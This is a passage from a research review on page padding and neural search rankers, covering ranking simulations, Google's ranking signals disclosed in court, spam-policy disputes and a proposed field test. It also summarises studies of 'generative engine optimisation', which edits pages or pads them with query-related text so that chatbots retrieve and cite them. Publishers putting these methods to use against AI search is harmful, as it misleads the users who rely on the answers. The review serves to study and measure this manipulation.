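| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, but it was weak from the start, so the winning profile was never a good indicator of quality. Most of the average fall had happened by round 5. In the news domain, the correlation was higher at round 15 (0.191) than at the start, so it would not have fallen in every domain if the simulation had stopped then.

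To check whether rewriting alone could explain the decline, Gao and colleagues ran a control with randomly chosen targets in three domains. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main simulation. This suggests that pursuing the ranker's preferences contributes to the decline. However, the control used only three random seeds per domain, and its correlation in debate started at 0.009 instead of 0.104.

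Another test suggests that these figures are noisy. When the researchers changed how they selected documents for rewriting in the debate domain, the starting correlation was 0.050, which differed by 0.054 from the earlier starting point, although no document had been rewritten yet. The runs probably sampled different queries. Because this difference is almost as large as the average fall of 0.068, the agreement across six domains is better evidence than the size of the fall in any one.

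Average document quality rose in retail, fell most in books, and changed by less than 0.1 in the other four domains. Documents for the same query did not become much more alike. Their average similarity changed by at most 0.014 on a scale where identical documents score 1, and in retail it fell. This differs from the copying in ranking competitions, probably because the rewriting LLM received target values for features instead of the winning documents.

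CHASE also largely excludes padding. The researchers prompted the rewriting LLM to keep each document about the same length, and they rejected any rewrite that changed the length by more than half. Even so, word count was among the features that best predicted winning in the books domain at the start, middle and end of the simulation.

### What a model of padding would need

The closest existing model is a simulation of keyword stuffing. *The Ranking Game* (Ben Basat and Kravi, 2016) simulates 20 news articles competing for each of 79 queries under BM25 over ten rounds. A page's reward was 1 divided by its rank, minus 0.05 for every query word added. Publishers could add up to three words per turn.

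With a penalty of 0.05 per word, moving up one place is worth more than the penalty for one word only if the page is already in the top four. Going from second to first is worth 0.5, equal to the penalty for ten words, while going from tenth to ninth is worth only 0.011. A page lower down would have to jump several places at once to gain more than it loses.

After the competition, the share of relevant articles in the top five had fallen from 48% to 45% because irrelevant pages had moved up, but the decrease was not statistically significant. Ben Basat and Kravi also tried filling each place at random from the pages whose scores were close to the best remaining one. When this random selection included pages scoring somewhat below 95% of the best, publishers added fewer words, since extra words no longer guaranteed a higher rank. When the range was narrower, they added more, perhaps because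 publishers of leading pages could raise their scores far enough above the rest to avoid the random selection.

This simulation includes document length and a price per word, but not a neural ranker, off-topic text or any income from the added text. A model of padding needs all of these. If a publisher adds $r$ query-related words and $o$ off-topic words, the payoff could be

$$u=P(\text{rank})+v\,o-c\,(r+o)$$

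where $P$ is the reward for the page's rank, $v$ is the advertising income per off-topic word, and $c$ is the cost of writing a word. The rank would come from a scoring function based on the injection experiments, in which query-related text tends to raise a neural score and off-topic text lowers it only slightly. Users' benefit would need a separate formula that falls as either kind of padding increases.

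In a simple game, two equally good pages compete for a first place worth 1, and either publisher can add query-related padding for 0.05. If neither does, each earns 0.5 on average. If only one does, it takes first place and earns 0.95, while the other earns nothing. Both therefore pad their pages and earn 0.45 each, and readers get two longer pages in the same order as before. Padding would then be widespread even though no publisher gained from it, and comparing ranks before and after would not reveal the padding.

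The number of advertising sentences a publisher can add to a page without losing first place depends on the page's lead. If a page leads by 0.05 and each off-topic sentence lowers its score by 0.02, the publisher can add two and stay first. If each sentence lowered the score by 0.06, the publisher could not add even one. A weak penalty would therefore mostly benefit publishers whose pages are well ahead, while those in close races would still have a reason to leave advertisements out.

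No published model seems to combine these parts. Dekel and colleagues penalize edits by how far they move a document from its original position in the space, but their model does not represent document length. Kurland and Tennenholtz propose simulating publishers' responses, such as adding query words, while training a ranker, so that it learns from the kinds of pages it would lead publishers to produce. That would require a realistic estimate of how much publishers pad their pages.

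## Observation of live search engines

Unlike nearly all the rankers in these experiments and simulations, commercial search engines use much more than a page's text, and they keep the details secret. Most of what outsiders know about Google's ranking comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case over the exclusive contracts that made Google the default search engine on many devices. The court had to decide which data Google should share with rivals, so it heard testimony about how Google uses that data to rank pages.

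### Google's disclosed ranking signals

In its September opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes Google's ranking signals as a pyramid. Raw signals, such as the number of clicks on a page or the words it contains, form the base. Google combines these into more complex signals, and the few "top-level" signals at the peak feed into the page's final score. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* reports that Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, said there were over 100 raw signals.

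One of the top-level signals is a neural ranker called RankEmbed, whose later version is RankEmbedBERT. Google trained it on a sample of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. It can find relevant pages even if the query lacks certain terms. According to a redacted trial document published by the U.S. Department of Justice, RankEmbed compares a query with a page by taking the dot product of their vectors, which makes it a dense retriever.

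The laboratory results for dense retrievers are therefore the closest guide to how RankEmbed might respond to padding. Under Contriever, off-topic text lowered a passage by about 14 places when added at the start and about 5 when added at the end. But Contriever was trained very differently from RankEmbed. Human raters might mark down a padded page, and a model trained on their scores could learn to do the same. It would learn less about padding from clicks, because people decide whether to click before they read the page.

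The next table lists the main signals in the court record. The last column is inference, because nobody outside Google has tested the signals separately.

| Signal | What it uses | How added text could change it |
|---|---|---|
| RankEmbed | Vectors for the query and the page | Directly, by changing the page's vector |
| Navboost | Past clicks on results for the same query | Only if readers respond differently |
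| PageRank | Links from other pages | Not directly |
| Popularity | Apparently, visits in the Chrome browser and number of links | Not directly |
| Quality | PageRank and other measures | Perhaps, if some of these measures assess the text |
| Spam score | Not disclosed | Perhaps, if the text resembles spam |

Google applies the signals in stages, as the laboratory systems do. According to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, Google's core algorithms first reduce the matching pages to several hundred and give each an initial score.

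### How much a better text score is worth

Google has not published the weights of its signals, so nobody outside Google can convert a laboratory rank shift into a shift on Google. A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an engine weights a page's text score at 0.4 and its score on everything else at 0.6, with both scores running from 0 to 1. Page A scores 0.80 on text and 0.50 on the rest, for a total of 0.62. Page B scores 0.75 on text and 0.70 on the rest, for a total of 0.72. Page A would need a text score of 1.05 to tie, which is above the maximum of 1, so no edit that changes only the text score could lift it above page B.

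If the two pages scored the same on everything else, a text score only 0.05 higher would put one above the other. Padding should therefore matter most between pages with similar links, clicks and reputations.

RankEmbed may also matter more for rare queries. Navboost is essentially a large table of past clicks, so it contains little about a query that few people have typed. The court found that RankEmbed had particularly helped Google with such queries, but the Justice Department's document warns that it can perform poorly on them. Both could be true if RankEmbed finds useful pages that word matching misses but isn't reliable enough to rank them by itself. In that case, clicks would be least likely to correct a neural ranker's mistakes on rare queries.

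Click data could also counteract padding over time. Google's user data includes whether and how quickly people return from a page to the search results. If an irrelevant opening paragraph makes readers go back, the page could fall further in the rankings than the added text had raised it. An advertisement at the end of a page might have little effect on this data, since many readers will have found their answer before reaching it.

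### Chatbots and site search

Chatbots often look up web pages before they answer a question, a process called grounding. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a system based on RankEmbed signals. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but the court found that its results are lower in quality than Search's fully ranked results.

FastSearch seems to be the best documented major live system that relies more heavily on a neural ranker than ordinary web search does. If it leaves out some of the signals that make padding less effective, the same edit could move a page further in Gemini's sources than in Google's results. But the court record doesn't list everything FastSearch uses, and no one seems to have tested whether this happens.

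Other chatbots depend on whichever search engine supplies their pages. A witness in the case said that Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, and Perplexity ranks the extracts it retrieves before an LLM writes the answer. A weakness in these rankers can affect the answer even if the reader never opens the padded page.

The search box on a single website, or a company's internal document search, may also depend heavily on text, because new documents have few clicks and internal documents often have few useful links. If an operator installs a released re-ranker such as monoT5 and adds no other signals, the system is very similar to those tested in the laboratory. But many of these systems have only one publisher, who has little reason to try to outrank its own pages. The risk of manipulation is greater on a marketplace where sellers write their own listings, or in a chatbot that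 retrieves text from a public forum.

### A year of product-review searches

People have complained for years that publishers are filling search results with optimised, low-quality pages. In *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, Confino (2024) reported one such complaint from a web search executive with 14 years in the business. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint more systematically by monitoring the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year.

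Many review sites earn money through affiliate marketing, in which a shop pays the site a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. Bevendorff and colleagues found that only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the reviews in search results did. They estimated the share on the web by running a baseline search system over ClueWeb22, a large web crawl made for research. Higher-ranked pages were, on average, more optimised, had more affiliate links, and showed signs of lower text quality.

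Google's updates removed some of the spam, but the improvement was mostly short-lived. Optimised pages left the results after an update, and others entered as publishers adapted. Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so the study doesn't support a simple "yes" to the question in its title, "Is Google Getting Worse?" Text quality declined in the results of all three engines.

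Observations of live search engines are good evidence that optimised pages rank well in commercial searches, but weak evidence about why. A company that pays for search optimisation may at once add text to its pages, build links, buy an established domain and make its site faster. It will also focus this effort on the queries where a high rank is worth the most money. Optimisation could therefore be strongly associated with rank even if the added text had no effect on rank.

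The comparison with ClueWeb22 doesn't isolate the effect of neural ranking either, because the commercial engines differ from the baseline in their links, click data and spam filters, as well as in how they match text. The study covered only product reviews, where the incentive to manipulate results is unusually strong.

### Changing results and altered result pages

Later measurements show that it is hard to attribute a change in rank to an edit. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated the same Google searches in October 2023 and March 2024. On average, only 35.7% of the pages returned for a query in October were returned again in March. A publisher who padded a page in October and found it missing in March would therefore have had little evidence that the padding was the cause.

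Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during that study, yet the average quality of the domains in the results changed little. The two studies measured different things, so this finding does not contradict the changes that Bevendorff and colleagues observed. Domain quality is a rating of a whole website, so it stays the same if a reputable site pads its pages. An average across many kinds of query can also hide a large change in product reviews.

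Measuring search engines from outside has since become less reliable. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises trade-press reports that Google has shown altered result pages to suspected rank trackers (automated services that check where pages rank) since September 2026. On these pages, social media sites and forums replace the sites the service is tracking. One tracker found that this affected 8.0% of its result pages from 13 September onwards, and the search-data company Ahrefs estimated between 5% and 20%, depending on the provider.

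Even the lower figures could hide the effect of a small edit. Suppose a page always ranks fifth for real users, but a tracker fails to find it in 8% of checks and records its rank as 100 each time. The page's average recorded rank is then $0.92\cdot5+0.08\cdot100=12.6$. This apparent fall of 7.6 places is larger than the average fall Parry and colleagues measured for any of the three neural rankers when they added off-topic text to the end of a passage.

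### Visibility in AI-generated answers

In an AI-generated answer, a publisher competes for citations and for space in the text. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) called editing pages for this purpose "generative engine optimisation". They built a set of 10,000 queries and had an LLM answer each one, with citations, using the top five Google results. They then compared how much the answer drew on a source before and after they edited that source.

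Their main measure of a source's visibility was a word count that gives more weight to text near the start of the answer:

$$\text{visibility}(c)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|\,e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s\in S}|s|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite source $c$, $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, and $\text{pos}(s)$ is its position. In an answer with four equally long sentences, a citation in the first counts about 2.1 times as much as one in the last.

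The best edits added quotations, statistics or references to sources, and raised visibility by roughly 30% to 40% relative to the unedited page. Keyword stuffing brought little or no improvement. The best edits also helped on Perplexity, a live product, but the researchers uploaded the sources as files instead of having Perplexity retrieve them. In practice, a page has to be retrieved before its text can influence the answer.

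*C-SEO Bench* (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion after testing such methods across several tasks and subject areas. Most of them were largely ineffective. Moving the source higher in the list of documents given to the LLM worked significantly better, and this is what traditional search engine optimisation tries to do. (Gao and colleagues took the starting documents for CHASE from this benchmark.)

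Exploiting the weaknesses of neural rankers may therefore affect a chatbot's answer more than edits aimed at the LLM that writes it. If padding a page with query-related text moves it from outside the retrieved set to near the top, the page can influence an answer it would otherwise have had no part in. *C-SEO Bench* doesn't show that padding can do this on a live system, because it measures the benefit of a higher position, not how a publisher achieves one.

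The benchmark also varied how many publishers used the same method, and the overall gains shrank as more of them adopted it, because sources compete for shares of the same answer. Suppose an answer divides its space equally among five sources, so that each gets 20%. If one publisher's edit increases its share by 40%, it gets 28% and the other four average 18%. If all five make an equally effective edit, each is back at 20%. An experiment that edits one page at a time would therefore show a 40% gain that disappears once every publisher makes the same edit.

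Publishers are already trying to influence AI search answers on a large scale. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps one network engaged in generative engine optimisation and points out that pages made for this purpose need no human readers, since a chatbot can pass their content on. This could weaken one of the limits on padding, because a page that nobody visits can't lose readers by being tedious and generates no record of people leaving quickly. According to *GEOHunter*, most audits of AI search start from the answers and examine which sources they cite. These audits can find low-quality sources, but they can't show which edits got a source cited.

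### Rules on keyword stuffing and mass-produced pages

As of November 2026, Google's spam policies ban attempts to manipulate its rankings or the AI-generated responses in its search results. Google enforces these policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

The policies' examples of keyword stuffing include phrases repeated until they sound unnatural and blocks of text that list cities. A separate rule on "scaled content abuse" covers large numbers of pages made mainly to rank well and not to help users, whether people or AI tools wrote them. Its examples include stitching together content from different pages without adding value, and creating pages that make little sense to a reader but contain search keywords. The second example fits the random words with a query attached that Tamber and Lin got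 into monoT5's top five.

It is harder to tell whether the rules prohibit ordinary padding. One fluent, on-topic sentence that doesn't answer the query is neither a list of keywords nor a mass-produced page. The general ban could still cover it if the publisher added it to manipulate the ranking, but a reviewer would have to infer that motive, and the sentence might equally be clumsy writing. Advertisements are generally acceptable, and the rules explicitly permit affiliate links and third-party advertising units, with some conditions. The two kinds of padding that did best in the laboratory, query-related sentences and promotion at the end of a passage, are therefore also among the hardest to prohibit.

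Google's written rules don't show how well it detects violations. They make independent checks harder because they also ban automated queries made without permission, including those that only check where pages rank.

### The dispute over site reputation

Google's most contested spam rule concerns text that a publisher places on someone else's site. For example, a payday lender might pay a respected newspaper to host a page of loan reviews, which then ranks higher than it would on the lender's own site. This practice, which the search industry calls "parasite SEO", can work because Google generally presumes a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. The page gains rank with no change to its wording, so even a ranker that judged text perfectly would not prevent it.

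Google introduced the rule in March 2024 and widened it that November. Publishers objected that it punished a legitimate source of income. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are normal business for news organisations. A penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight. The Current reported that the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025. European publishers' groups raised similar concerns.

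On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) reports that the Commission had found indications that news sites dropped in Google's search results when they carried promotional material from third parties. The Commission could fine Google's parent company, Alphabet, up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

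Google called the inquiry misguided in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*. It argues that users think they are dealing with a trusted site when they are dealing with whoever paid for the page. It also says that allowing parasite SEO would push down smaller sites that compete with their own content, and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found Google's policy valid and consistently applied.

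A newspaper's reputation is weak evidence of the quality of loan reviews that its staff didn't write. But whether a page is "parasitic" depends on why the newspaper published it, and an honest commercial partnership can look much like a dishonest one to outsiders. Google currently tells reviewers to consider factors such as design, stated authorship, duplicated text and editorial control, none of which is decisive alone.

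Google offered concessions in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026), and changed its enforcement on 30 August. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) states that penalties that human reviewers impose under this rule no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (EEA; the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though they still apply elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the section from its host site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that the results may be similar, since a section that no longer benefits from its host's reputation can fall far in the rankings without any penalty.

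The Commission welcomed the change. Its spokesman called it a repeal of the policy and said the Commission would monitor whether the new approach complied with the law, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. The Commission had aimed to finish its inquiry within 12 months, but it doesn't appear to have formally closed it. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million for other conduct, namely favouring Google's own services in search and restricting app developers on Google Play.

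The European change may also create a natural experiment. When Google separates a section from its host, the text stays the same while the reputation behind it changes. Researchers could follow such sections in European results to estimate how much of their rank had come from the host, and so roughly how much is left for the text to influence. However, Google hasn't said when each separation takes effect.

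### The missing field test of padding

None of these studies isolates the effect of padding under a neural ranker, and no published field study seems to do so. Bevendorff and colleagues observed pages that differed in many ways at once. In the studies of AI answers, researchers edited pages deliberately, but they mainly tested how an LLM uses documents it has already received. The court record shows that Google uses a neural ranker, but not how that ranker responds to an added sentence.

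Researchers could run a direct test with a publisher that has many similar pages. They would randomly assign each page to receive an off-topic sentence, a query-related sentence containing query words, an equally long query-related sentence without those words, or no addition. The publisher could then track the pages' average positions in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners. Using this tool would avoid both the ban on automated queries and the altered result pages.

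The test would need to be large because live rankings change so much anyway. Suppose the ordinary changes in a page's rank over the test period have a standard deviation of 10 places, and padding moves a page by 2 places on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot10^2}{2^2}\approx392$$

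pages in each group, or nearly 1,600 in total. They would need more if the pages affected one another's ranks, as pages from the same site might.

Even a clear result would measure the response of the whole search engine. If adding the sentence that relates to the query but contains none of its words raised pages' ranks, exact word matching could not be the direct cause, but RankEmbed would be only one possible explanation. Google could easily distinguish RankEmbed's effect from the others by scoring the original and padded pages with RankEmbed alone and comparing those scores with the final rankings.
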